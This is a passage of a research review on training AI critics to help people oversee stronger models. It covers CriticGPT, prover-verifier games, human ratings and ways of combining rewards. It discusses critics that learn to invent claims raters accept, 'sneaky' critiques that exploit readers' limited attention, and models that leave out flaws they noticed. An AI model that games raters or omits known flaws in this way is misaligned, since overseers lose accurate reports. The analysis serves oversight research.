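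A verifier also has to check the critic's claims, and some models don't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, added untrained critics to five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, the weaker model became better at judging the stronger one's answers, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong ones. On code, the critic could give the judge a counterexample to test. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked far less after reading a critique, taking the critic's word instead. If a verifier did this in the game, the critic would have little reason to include a witness.

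### Is a small verifier a fair stand-in for a person?

The game trains critics to write critiques that a model can check. Its value for oversight depends on whether people can check them too. In the original game, the texts became more legible to people as they became easier for the model to check, but they were solutions to grade-school problems.

The nearest evidence on critiques comes from Marro and colleagues. Eight models wrote mathematics questions, answered each other's and criticised the answers. When the model judges disagreed about a critique, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science settled the dispute, using any tools they liked. The researchers then had each model settle the same disputes. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions, agreed consistently with the people, and using its decisions instead of theirs hardly changed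 the ranking of the models.

This suggests that judging a specific claim can be much easier than solving the problem, for both experts and weak models. It doesn't show that a weak model resembles an overseer with little time or expertise. The critics also had not trained against the judges, so they had no chance to learn which false claims a weak model would believe but a person would not.

Small verifiers also become unreliable when the material is too hard for them. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to simulate a human reviewer questioning the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. When Sonnet kept its original answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A critic trained against such a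 verifier would learn little about what makes a critique checkable.

Even a small verifier may know terms that an overseer doesn't, such as "prefix collision". Tools can give the overseer an advantage instead. An overseer with a Python interpreter can run the code on a failing input in seconds, whereas a verifier without one has to predict what the code will do.

Another obstacle is that the human reliability h in Zhang and colleagues' theorem has to hold for every response the model might give, including accurate responses that are deliberately hard to check. A sneaky critic could therefore exploit the limits of the reader's attention as well as misstate the facts. An average success rate across readers, like the one Kirchner and colleagues measured, does not show that h holds for every response. Zhang and colleagues have not tested any people, though they propose a study that would record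 which checks people choose and where they go wrong.

The question could be settled by extending the test proposed earlier for downstream improvement, in which people judge critiques from several points in a critic's training. The extended test would compare critics that start from the same model but are trained in one of three ways: for downstream improvement, against a fixed judge, or in the full game with verifiers of several sizes. Each critic would play both the helpful and the sneaky role, critiquing programs whose bugs the researchers know. People would judge these critiques, and so would small models that took no part in the training.

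The assumption would gain support if critiques that fooled the small models also tended to fool people, and if people's accuracy on the helpful critic's claims rose as the game went on. It would fail if the verifier became harder to fool but people's accuracy did not rise. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 78% would take roughly 470 judgements per critic, by the standard calculation for independent judgements, and more if each person judged many critiques. Kirchner and colleagues collected many times that number of judgements on solutions, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

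## What do human ratings teach a critic?

The small verifier in that experiment would stand in for people. Developers can also ask people about critiques directly and train the critic on their answers. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to imitate critiques that people had written, and in 2024 they trained CriticGPT on people's ratings.

### Learning from critiques that people wrote

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model to summarize a particular aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticize such summaries. It learned by imitating examples from paid labelers, without reinforcement learning. Labelers also marked whether each of the model's critiques was valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict these marks. The prediction, a number between 0 and 1, is the critique's helpfulness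 score.

In the main experiment, labelers listed every criticism they could think of for a summary. Some of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. Some summaries were deliberately misleading. Their writers had added a subtle flaw and recorded what it was. Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. That is about two thirds more often, though each figure is uncertain by about five points, and Saunders and colleagues report the increase as 50%.

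Labelers who were shown a list of suggestions might have accepted bad ones. To check this, the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged the other labelers' criticisms. They considered 71% valid when the labelers had the model's help and 73% when they didn't, so the help did not noticeably raise the share of invalid criticisms.

This is close to a test of legibility, because people had to sort good critiques from bad ones and someone who knew the flaw checked the outcome. However, the task was fairly easy and took people up to about ten minutes. The model was also trained to imitate people from the same pool of labelers, so it was unlikely to write critiques that none of them would have written, a safeguard that reinforcement learning removes.

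An earlier trial gave weaker results. Labelers chose the better answer, and the researchers treated the verdict of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques written by people made individual labelers significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques improved accuracy only slightly, which could be due to chance.

### Flaws that a model recognises but does not state

People can only rate what a critic writes. To estimate how much a critic leaves out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: writing a good answer, recognising a flawed one, and putting the flaw into words. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in three ways:

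- **Generation:** pick an answer at random.
- **Discrimination:** pick the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique:** have the model criticise both answers, ask a person how serious each valid critique is, and pick the answer with the less serious one.

One of their measures is how often the chosen answer beats a random one from the pair. Choosing at random scores 50%. Always choosing the better answer scores 75%, because half the time that answer is compared with itself, and the tie counts as half a win.

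If a model scores higher on discrimination than on critique, it can recognise some poor answers without explaining to a person what is wrong with them. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries, about as wide in large models as in small ones. They also found a gap for a type of logic puzzle, but critique scored higher than discrimination on addition and reading comprehension.

The gap between how well a model discriminates and how well it critiques depends on more than knowledge the model fails to state. A model that writes critiques can guess at a flaw and leave the person or program checking the critique to find out whether the guess is right. A model that only discriminates might recognise a labeler's writing style and know that this labeler makes many mistakes, without noticing a specific one.

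McAleese and colleagues found that critics could do better on code than discriminators, which were models they trained to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

More direct evidence comes from models whose reasoning people can read. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1 handled a problem that gave two conflicting amounts of yarn, "1/4 of a skein" and "182 yards". The model's reasoning identified the conflict but then settled on an interpretation, and the final answer didn't mention the conflict. Ratings could discourage a critic from leaving out a flaw it had found only if the rater also knew about the flaw.

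### Training CriticGPT on ratings

McAleese and colleagues gave raters that knowledge by having them create the flaws themselves. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
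3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the program. Three come from models, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug description.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict how contractors would rank critiques overall.
5. The critic trains with PPO to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Contractors rate each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it points out the inserted bug, whether it misses any clear and severe problem, whether it contains a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it is, and how good it is overall compared with the others.

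The reward model learns only from the overall ranking. Contractors had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques, but these qualities affect the reward only through the contractor's overall judgement. The form has no question about whether the contractor could confirm the critique's claims, or how long that took.

### Why a known bug makes ratings more reliable

Without a known bug, raters may struggle to check obscure claims or notice what a critique has missed, so style can influence their preferences more. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious flaw for a critic to find. McAleese and colleagues had two contractors compare the same critiques of code. The contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when the code was ordinary low-rated code, but they agreed much more often when it had an inserted bug and they could read the bug's description.

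Agreement gives a rough idea of how many ratings are wrong. If two raters each pick the better critique with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Saunders and colleagues report that raters agree on about 75% of comparisons of critiques. If raters make mistakes independently and equally often, each is right about 85% of the time, so about one comparison in seven would teach the reward model the wrong preference. Agreement can also overstate accuracy when raters share a bias. If they all like long critiques, for example, they'll agree more often without being right more often.

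McAleese and colleagues also trained critics on ratings of unmodified code only. These critics did far worse in tests where GPT-4 answered the rating questions in place of people, and the researchers suspect that noisier ratings led to a worse reward model. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) similarly reports that a model judge scored critiques more reliably when it had a reference critique for comparison.

Knowing the bug makes it harder, though, for a contractor to judge whether a critique is legible. A contractor who inserted the startswith() mistake into the file-opening function will see at once that the false warning about directory traversal misses the bug. But they will also understand "Prefix collision in the containment check; use commonpath" without effort, and may reward it for being concise. An overseer, who doesn't have the bug description, would still have to work out what that critique means.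 The ratings are therefore better evidence of whether a critique is right than of whether someone else could tell that it is right.

### What contractors preferred and what they found

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to other contractors' critiques more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons on natural errors, which earlier raters had found in ChatGPT's code. The natural errors were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to find.

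CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to contractors writing shorter reviews, then to their sometimes lacking the necessary knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, and lastly to some bugs being hard to find. A contractor who misses a bug because they don't know a library well may also be unable to check a critic's claim about the bug.

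The researchers then applied the critic to ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one person had rated "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

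The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a review that didn't depend on the critic. If the critic reported problems in half of the flawless answers, that 24% would be 12% of the whole set. If it reported problems in a quarter of them, the share would be 6%. The contractors had also read an argument against the answer before rating it, and no answer key showed whether they were right to change the rating.

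In another experiment, contractors wrote critiques with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They kept many comments unchanged and deleted many others, but seldom edited comments or added their own. Other contractors rated these joint critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They also found fewer invented bugs and nitpicks in the joint critiques than in CriticGPT's, but more than in the ones people wrote without help.

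So contractors could filter out some of the false claims, at least when they could run code, look up documentation and take their time.

### Finding more bugs or making fewer false claims

A critic has to balance precision, the share of its claims that are right, against recall, the share of real flaws that it reports. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to point out a given bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs and nitpicks.

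They control this balance with a method called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). A CriticGPT critique consists of highlights, which are passages quoted from the answer, each followed by a comment. FSBS makes the critic continue when it might otherwise have stopped:

1. The search program adds the opening mark of a highlight, and the critic writes four continuations.
2. The program keeps the two continuations that the reward model scores highest.
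3. It removes any closing remarks from these two and adds another opening mark, and the critic writes four continuations of each.
4. The program repeats the selection and continuation until there have been four rounds of writing. This gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques.

The program then picks the critique with the highest value of

S = r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of highlights and λ is the length modifier. For example, take a critique with one highlight and a score of 2.0, and another with four highlights and a score of 1.2. With λ at 0.2, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 2.0. With λ at 0.4, the long one wins by 2.8 to 2.4.

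McAleese and colleagues tested four settings, which gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of two, three, four and five highlights. They used the setting that averaged four for most of their results. Higher settings made the critiques more comprehensive but added spurious claims. ChatGPT's critiques also became more comprehensive with the same search and reward model, but did not reach high precision. The researchers don't know which setting would help raters most. Finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each one, which they considered too expensive.

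Without the search, reinforcement learning could leave CriticGPT less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on natural errors. One explanation the researchers offer is that training made the critic more cautious, so it made fewer false claims but missed more flaws. Another is that CriticGPT received less training compute than ChatGPT.

Another comparison supports the explanation based on computation. The researchers trained a version of ChatGPT in a way closer to CriticGPT's training, and CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on natural errors. But the ratings also influenced what the critic looked for. It did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues say it learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors had rarely inserted.

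### Claims that raters cannot check

Knowing about a bug helps a rater check only the critique's claim about that bug. In a sample from McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT reviews a function that encrypts text. It warns that importing the library pycryptodome as "Crypto" instead of its "preferred" name "Cryptodome" could cause a clash with an older, insecure library. It also objects that the function discards the tag that would reveal tampering with the message.

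The researchers say at least one of these comments is invented but don't say which. The complaint about the tag is right. The warning about the name is partly wrong, because pycryptodome normally uses "Crypto", and "Cryptodome" belongs to a separate version of the library. But a clash with the older library is a real possibility. A rater would need to know the libraries or look them up to tell which claims are right.

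CriticGPT's critique of the file-opening function is also mixed. It is right that people could get around the startswith() test with symbolic links or similarly named directories, but the fix it recommends, commonpath, does not by itself stop symbolic links. Another comment criticises the code for opening files only for reading, then warns against opening them "without a specific mode", although read-only is a specific mode.

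Studies from 2026 suggest that experts still struggle to identify false claims. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Scientists in the relevant fields spent an average of about seven minutes on each rating.

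The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the models' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the human reviewer they had rated best on each paper. But they considered the models' correct criticisms more significant. This resembles the trade-off in CriticGPT, although no one had trained these models on such ratings for the study.

A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness for 86% of them, but raters who call nearly everything correct agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If both scientists called about the same share of criticisms incorrect, these figures imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other did too only about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, which is less affected by lopsided ratings and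 gives 0.82. The scientists agreed on whether a criticism was significant 60% of the time.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts catch errors planted in a model judge's assessments of teaching videos. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct outputs. Noticing a problem didn't always lead them to change their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of the cases with planted errors and 17% of the cases without them.

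Such error rates could teach a critic to make things up. Suppose the critic gains 1 point for every claim that raters accept and loses 1 for every claim they reject. If they reject 44% of false claims, each additional false claim earns an average of 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 points. To remove this incentive, the penalty for a rejected claim would have to be at least 1.27 times the reward for an accepted one.

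The question about missing problems has its own weakness, because a detailed critique may draw the rater's attention away from what it leaves out. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* raises this possibility based on its small trial.

### Style, length and the reward model

Instructions to prefer concise critiques may not cancel the effect of length, since a long critique has more chances to mention the known bug. The clearest recent evidence on length comes from model raters. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) compares peer reviews by people and AI systems, using quality scores that appear to come from a model. The AI reviews scored 0.65 points higher on average, but adjusting for factors that included length reduced the gap by about 74%. The scoring rubric also could not show whether a review's claims were correct.

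*MM-CRITIC* found that its model judge tended to give longer critiques higher scores. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model rated feedback from teaching assistants lower than people did, and model-written feedback higher. These biases matter even for a critic trained on human ratings, because the critic learns from the ratings through a reward model, which is also a model judge, although one trained on human ratings. If the reward model overrates some kind of critique, reinforcement learning will make the critic write more critiques of that kind, and a search like FSBS will select them.

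Saunders and colleagues found signs of this limit without using reinforcement learning. They took pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, and had the model write several critiques of each. They then labeled as worse the summary whose critique had the highest helpfulness score. Generating more critiques made this choice more accurate, but accuracy seemed to level off below what the model achieved by directly judging whether each summary had a flaw. In a separate test, they used critiques to choose the best of several answers. Choosing from four answers worked better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have worked worse than choosing from four, though the results are too noisy to be sure.

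The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score favours nitpicks. One of their samples is a summary of why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, wanted a more limited view of human rights. The summary misspells "principles" as "principals", and all five critiques shown are about that word. The critique with the highest helpfulness score, 0.73, gave the correct spelling, and the labeler also marked it as helpful. Anyone can check this critique in a second, but it doesn't help the reader decide whether the summary gives Pompeo's reasons correctly.

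### Do highly rated critiques lead to correct judgements?

McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people judge difficult competition programs. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The critic was an early version without FSBS. It wrote only one critique per program, whereas ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find correct solutions to these problems. The result may therefore be due more to the critic missing bugs than to people failing to understand its critiques. Still, the strong preference for CriticGPT's critiques comes without evidence that they make people's verdicts more accurate.

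In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied which parts of a model's help make people more accurate. Online workers checked factual claims by Google's Gemini models with help from an AI assistant that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output and focused on 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident.

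People who saw only the search results and quotes were correct 79.3% of the time when the assistant's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be chance). Also showing people the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

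A critique usually includes both reasoning and a verdict, and an overall rating does not show which part the rater relied on. If a critique's verdict happened to be right, people could rate it as highly without evidence as with it.

The benefit also depended on the workers' experience. By a later round, the same pool of workers had become better at checking facts without help. The quotes no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output, which included the assistant's verdict and confidence, reduced it. A reward model trained on beginners' ratings could therefore keep rewarding help that makes experienced overseers less accurate.

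## How can human ratings be combined with downstream improvement?

Human ratings can teach a critic to write critiques that people like but that matter little, such as spelling corrections. If the critic is rewarded for downstream improvement instead, its critiques can help a reviser even if no person can follow them. A mixed reward uses both signals, and what the critic learns depends heavily on the formula that combines them.

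H is people's rating of a critique and D is its downstream improvement, both scaled so that 1 is the best possible score. The scores below, for two critiques of the file-opening function, are invented. Critique A is that the function gives no message when it refuses a file. People can confirm this in seconds, but fixing it hardly improves the function, so H is 0.9 and D is 0.2. Critique B is the compressed one, "Prefix collision in the containment check; use commonpath". Most raters struggle with it, but the reviser usually makes the right repair, so H is 0.3 and D is 0.7.

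| Form | Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | wH + (1 − w)D | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.4 | wH + (1 − w)D | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Product | H × D | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | D if H ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Stages | H first, then D | 0.9, then 0.2 | 0.3, then 0.7 |

All of these formulas would give the highest reward to the concrete critique with the path /safedir_old/payroll.txt, which might score 0.9 on H and 0.7 on D. The choice of formula matters when the critic hasn't found a critique that scores well on both.

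### What the critic can trade away

With a weighted sum, a large enough rise in D can make up for any drop in H. A scores 0.2 + 0.7w and B scores 0.7 − 0.4w, so A scores higher once w passes 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. No weight below 1 rules out critiques that people can't use. At w = 0.5, a critique that nobody finds helpful but that always leads to a perfect repair scores 0.5, the same as B. A critique that everyone finds helpful but that changes nothing also scores 0.5.

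Multiplying H by D rewards proportional changes in each score. Going from A to B cuts H to a third, but the product still increases because D rises to three and a half times its old value. The critic can't let either score fall to zero, but while D is small, a small absolute gain in D can offset a large loss in H. For example, raising D from 0.02 to just over 0.04 more than offsets halving H.

Multiplying H by D also works badly for correct answers. No revision can improve a correct answer, so D is at most 0, and a helpful critique that reports no flaws gets no reward. If the revision makes the answer worse, D is negative, so a higher H lowers the reward. Among harmful critiques, training would therefore favour those that people rate lower. Developers could avoid this by multiplying H by the quality of the revised answer instead of by its improvement.

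Under a threshold, downstream improvement can't make up for a human rating below the minimum, but the critic earns no extra reward for exceeding that minimum. A critique with H at 0.5 and D at 0.25 scores higher than A, although people find A much more helpful.

A threshold also needs reliable ratings. Suppose H is the chance that a rater calls the critique helpful, and a single rater's vote decides whether it passes. B then passes 30% of the time and averages 0.21, while A averages 0.18, so B scores higher, with the same values as under the product. If at least two of three raters must approve, B passes only about 22% of the time, and A scores higher, at 0.19 to B's 0.15.

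If the critic is trained in stages, the second stage can undo what it learned in the first. Suppose that after training on H, the critic is nine times as likely to write A as B. If the second stage rewards D but penalises drift from the first-stage critic, it multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.5/β), where 0.5 is B's advantage in D and β is the strength of the penalty. The same formula described the target of RCO's training. With β at 0.5, the critic still writes A about 77% of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes B about 94% of the time and has lost most of what it learned from the ratings.

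### Verdicts first, revisions second

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a critic keeps what it learns in one stage of training during the next. They adopted staged training after rewards based only on revisions had failed in preliminary experiments on grade-school mathematics. Rewarding correct revised answers, or improvement over the first answer, made the critic too cautious. The reviser spoiled fewer right answers but didn't correct many more wrong ones. A third reward gave 1 for a corrected answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. It led to more corrections, but the reviser kept spoiling right answers. Under all three rewards, the critic became better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

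In Critique-RL's first stage, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the answer matches the answer key. In the second stage, the reward is

R = R_revision + β₁ · R_verdict

with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. R_revision is 1 if the revised answer is right. Critique-RL therefore combines stages with a weighted sum. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in its description of the experiments and 0.9 in an appendix, which would put the verdict's share of the total weight at 17% or 47%. The researchers report that the results are not sensitive to the setting.

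They also trained critics with parts of the method removed. The table shows results for a critic and reviser built on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. MATH contains competition problems and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions. Each cell gives the percentage of correct revised answers, then the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Training | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 45.9 / 78.7 | 54.7 / 68.2 |
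| Second stage only | 47.6 / 79.7 | 53.9 / 66.5 |
| Both, without the verdict reward and drift penalty in the second | 47.3 / 77.7 | 53.5 / 61.6 |
| Both, complete | 48.6 / 82.8 | 56.7 / 69.9 |

On AQuA, the critic lost 6.6 points of verdict accuracy when the second stage rewarded only revisions, but gained 1.7 points with the verdict reward and the penalty. The loss on MATH was only one point, so the risk of forgetting depends on the task. The complete method also did better than the second stage alone, although part of that gain may have come from the extra training. AQuA's test set has only about 250 questions, so small differences there mean little.

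A verdict carries much less information than a human rating. The false warning about directory traversal would earn the full verdict reward because the function is faulty. For news summaries, which have no answer key, Xi and colleagues used a reward model to score both the first summary and the revision. The critic earned part of its reward by predicting the reward model's score of the first summary, and its average error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 points. The prediction reward and the revision's score then both depended on the same model judge, so a critic that learned the judge's preferences could gain on both.

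### Requiring a good critique and a good revision

The filter in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* multiplies two yes-or-no checks, so a critique passes only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is useful. The paper doesn't state whether a person or a model judges usefulness. The correctness check applies only to the revised answer, so a critique of an answer that was already correct can also pass.

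The checks select training examples for the stronger model that receives the critiques, rather than rewarding the critic. That model learns to write, without a critique, what it would have written after reading one. Its average accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On a set of science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers don't report a run without the usefulness check, so it's unclear how much that check contributed. A developer could use the same filter to choose critiques for a critic to imitate, with people applying the usefulness check.

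Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, let a model judge do the combining. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It scores four things:

- whether the critique is accurate, specific and important
- whether the reviser followed it
- whether the aspect it criticised improved
- whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the task

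The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAISCORE, and only this score is used as the reward. It is meant to reward a critique only if the critique names a real weakness that the reviser then repairs. But no formula ties the overall score to the four others, so the judge could still give a high score to a critique that failed on one of them.

The researchers wanted to score the critique and the revision together because a good critique doesn't always lead to a good revision. When they replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one and kept the 8-billion-parameter reviser, the judge's rating of the critiques rose by 0.13 on a ten-point scale, but the score for how well the reviser followed them fell by 0.22. For a martial-arts story, the larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's role, the climax and the ending, and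 the reviser adopted only isolated parts of it. The smaller critic proposed local changes, and the reviser made most of them.

Kim and colleagues then compared TAISCORE with rewards for the critique alone and for the revision alone. The table shows how much a Qwen3-8B reviser improved on its first answers, which scored 72.33 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks.

| What the reviser received | Gain in points |
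|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | 1.01 |
| A TAISCORE critic's critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for critique quality | 1.90 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for the revision | 2.11 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 2.78 |

The critic rewarded for the revision added 1.10 points compared with general advice, and the TAISCORE critic added 1.77. This is the best evidence that a mixed reward can produce more useful critiques than either signal alone, but a model supplied both signals. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample of the critiques and revisions, it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the comparisons in which both had a preference, but people might still disagree with both models.

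Three students also judged answers to 50 prompts. They preferred answers from a model that had learned from the TAISCORE critic's revisions to the original model's answers, by 42 to 3 with 5 ties. They didn't read any critiques or compare TAISCORE with the two simpler rewards.

If a critique's reward depends on the reviser acting on it, the critic could learn to report only the flaws that its reviser can fix. For example, a critique that correctly reports that the file function follows symbolic links would get little reward if the reviser couldn't repair this. The overseer may need that warning most of all, because the flaw will still be there after the revision.

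### Signals from students and authors

Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, started with 363 student essays from an economics course, each with three peer reviews and a revised version. They trained a critic to imitate the reviews and a second model to imitate how students revise. The critic then wrote several reviews of each essay, the second model revised the essay once in response to each, and GPT-4 scored the revisions using the course's grading rubric. They then trained the critic to favor the review that led to the best revision over the one that led to the worst.

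The students' work shaped both models, but the reward contains no human ratings. The researchers thought involving students at every step was impractical, because it would take too long and an immature system might harm them. The simulated student they used in training imitated real students imperfectly. In ten essays checked by hand, real students made an average of 4.5 changes that followed the feedback and 1.4 that went beyond it. The simulated student made 1.1 to 3.6 changes that followed the feedback, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, and 1.3 to 4.1 that went beyond it. A critic trained with this simulation can therefore earn credit for changes it never suggested.

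Nair and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the teaching quality of the reviews, including whether they encouraged students to find improvements themselves. These ratings did not track the quality of the revisions. GPT-4's reviews scored 72.5 for teaching quality, and essays revised with them scored 77.0. Reviews from the critic that only imitated students scored 63.1, but essays revised with them scored 79.4. The researchers suggest that the imitating critic gave more explicit instructions, which help with the next draft but leave the student less to work out. Anyone combining the two scores into one reward would have to choose how much weight to give learning relative to improving the draft.

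In one version of the training, GPT-4's ratings of the reviews' teaching quality rose from 63.1 to 72.4, although the reward didn't include teaching quality. The revised essays' score ended where it started, at 79.4. Rewarding revisions therefore didn't lower the reviews' rated teaching quality, but GPT-4's ratings correlated only moderately with those of two human annotators (0.40 on 21 reviews).

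*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used authors' real replies to reviewers of about 19,000 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. GPT-4.1 read the replies and labelled whether the authors agreed with each reviewer comment and whether they promised to act on it. A comment counts as successful only if they did both, so the measure is a product of two human signals. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate successful comments. They then trained it to prefer sets of comments that included more successful ones, and to prefer original comments over versions that the researchers had another model make vague, inaccurate or otherwise worse.

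Thirteen authors judged the resulting feedback on their own papers. They considered 58.1% of the trained model's 62 comments valid, compared with 41.5% of the untrained model's 65, and would have acted on 40.3% and 32.3%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant in samples this small, but the trained model's comments scored significantly higher for specificity and helpfulness.

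An author's promise to act on a comment is weaker evidence than an improved paper, and nobody measured whether the papers improved. Even the reply "We will leave this to future work" counts as action. Authors also have reasons to agree with reviewers who will decide on their paper, as Mun and colleagues acknowledge. Two annotators agreed in 87% of cases on whether the authors accepted a comment, but one label was so common that Cohen's kappa was zero.

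Two related projects also learn from authors' replies. *RbtAct* (2026) matches each point in a review to the authors' reply and labels the point's effect, then trains a model to prefer points that lead to changes or commitments. *ActReview* (2026) combines training data based on authors' replies with rubric-based rewards. For its benchmark, annotators check that the reply addresses the reviewer's concern and contains a concrete revision. *ActReview* treats that revision as one of several good options, since authors can often resolve a concern in different ways.

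The table compares the main designs, along with CriticGPT.

| Design | Who or what judges the critique | Who or what judges the result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Answer key, or a reward model for summaries | The same source | Stages and weighted sum |
| *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* | Usefulness check, source not stated | Correctness check | Product |
| Kim and colleagues | Model | The same model | Overall score from the model |
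| Nair and colleagues | Nobody | Model, after a simulated revision | None |
| Mun and colleagues | Authors, through a model's labels | Authors' promises, through a model's labels | Product |
| McAleese and colleagues (CriticGPT) | Contractors, through a reward model | Nobody | None |

None of these designs combines people's ratings of critiques with measured downstream improvement in one reward. Code review would be a natural place to try this, because developers can accept or reject a comment and tests can measure whether the resulting change improved the program. Acceptance would be an imperfect rating, since developers may accept a harmless comment to avoid an argument.

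### Collecting enough ratings

Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can easily provide. Each of RCO's critics wrote four critiques of each of 8,000 answers, or 32,000 critiques. The scientists who rated criticisms of journal papers took about seven minutes per criticism. At that rate, rating 32,000 critiques once would take about 3,700 hours. Many critiques are probably easier to rate than criticisms of scientific papers, but a reliable threshold needs several ratings of each critique.

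A product or threshold can reduce the work of rating, because a critique that leads to no improvement earns zero reward whatever people think of it. Developers can therefore run the reviser first and send raters only the critiques that led to an improvement. If a quarter of them do, the 3,700 hours fall to about 930. A weighted sum doesn't allow this, because an unsuccessful critique can still earn reward from its rating.

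The usual solution is to collect some human ratings and train a model to predict the rest, as McAleese and colleagues did for CriticGPT. The human half of the mixed reward then comes from another model judge. Mun and colleagues trained such a predictor on authors' responses, but used it only to evaluate feedback. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.75 for both agreement and action. Because the predictor had learned only from comments written by people, the researchers added a separate quality filter in case it missed errors typical of models.

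The predictor also shows that two signals may contain little more information than one. It predicted that authors would agree with 14.9% of the trained model's comments, act on 14.7%, and do both for 14.7%. Requiring agreement as well as action therefore left the predicted rate unchanged to one decimal place.

Prediction errors become more harmful once the critic trains against them. With a threshold of 0.5, a rating model that overrates critique B by just 0.2 lets B earn 0.7 and beat A. The critic writes many critiques, and training reinforces the ones that happen to pass the threshold. Developers could collect new human ratings of the highest-scoring critiques and retrain the rating model on them, much as a prover-verifier game retrains its verifier.

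### Putting ratings and revisions on the same scale

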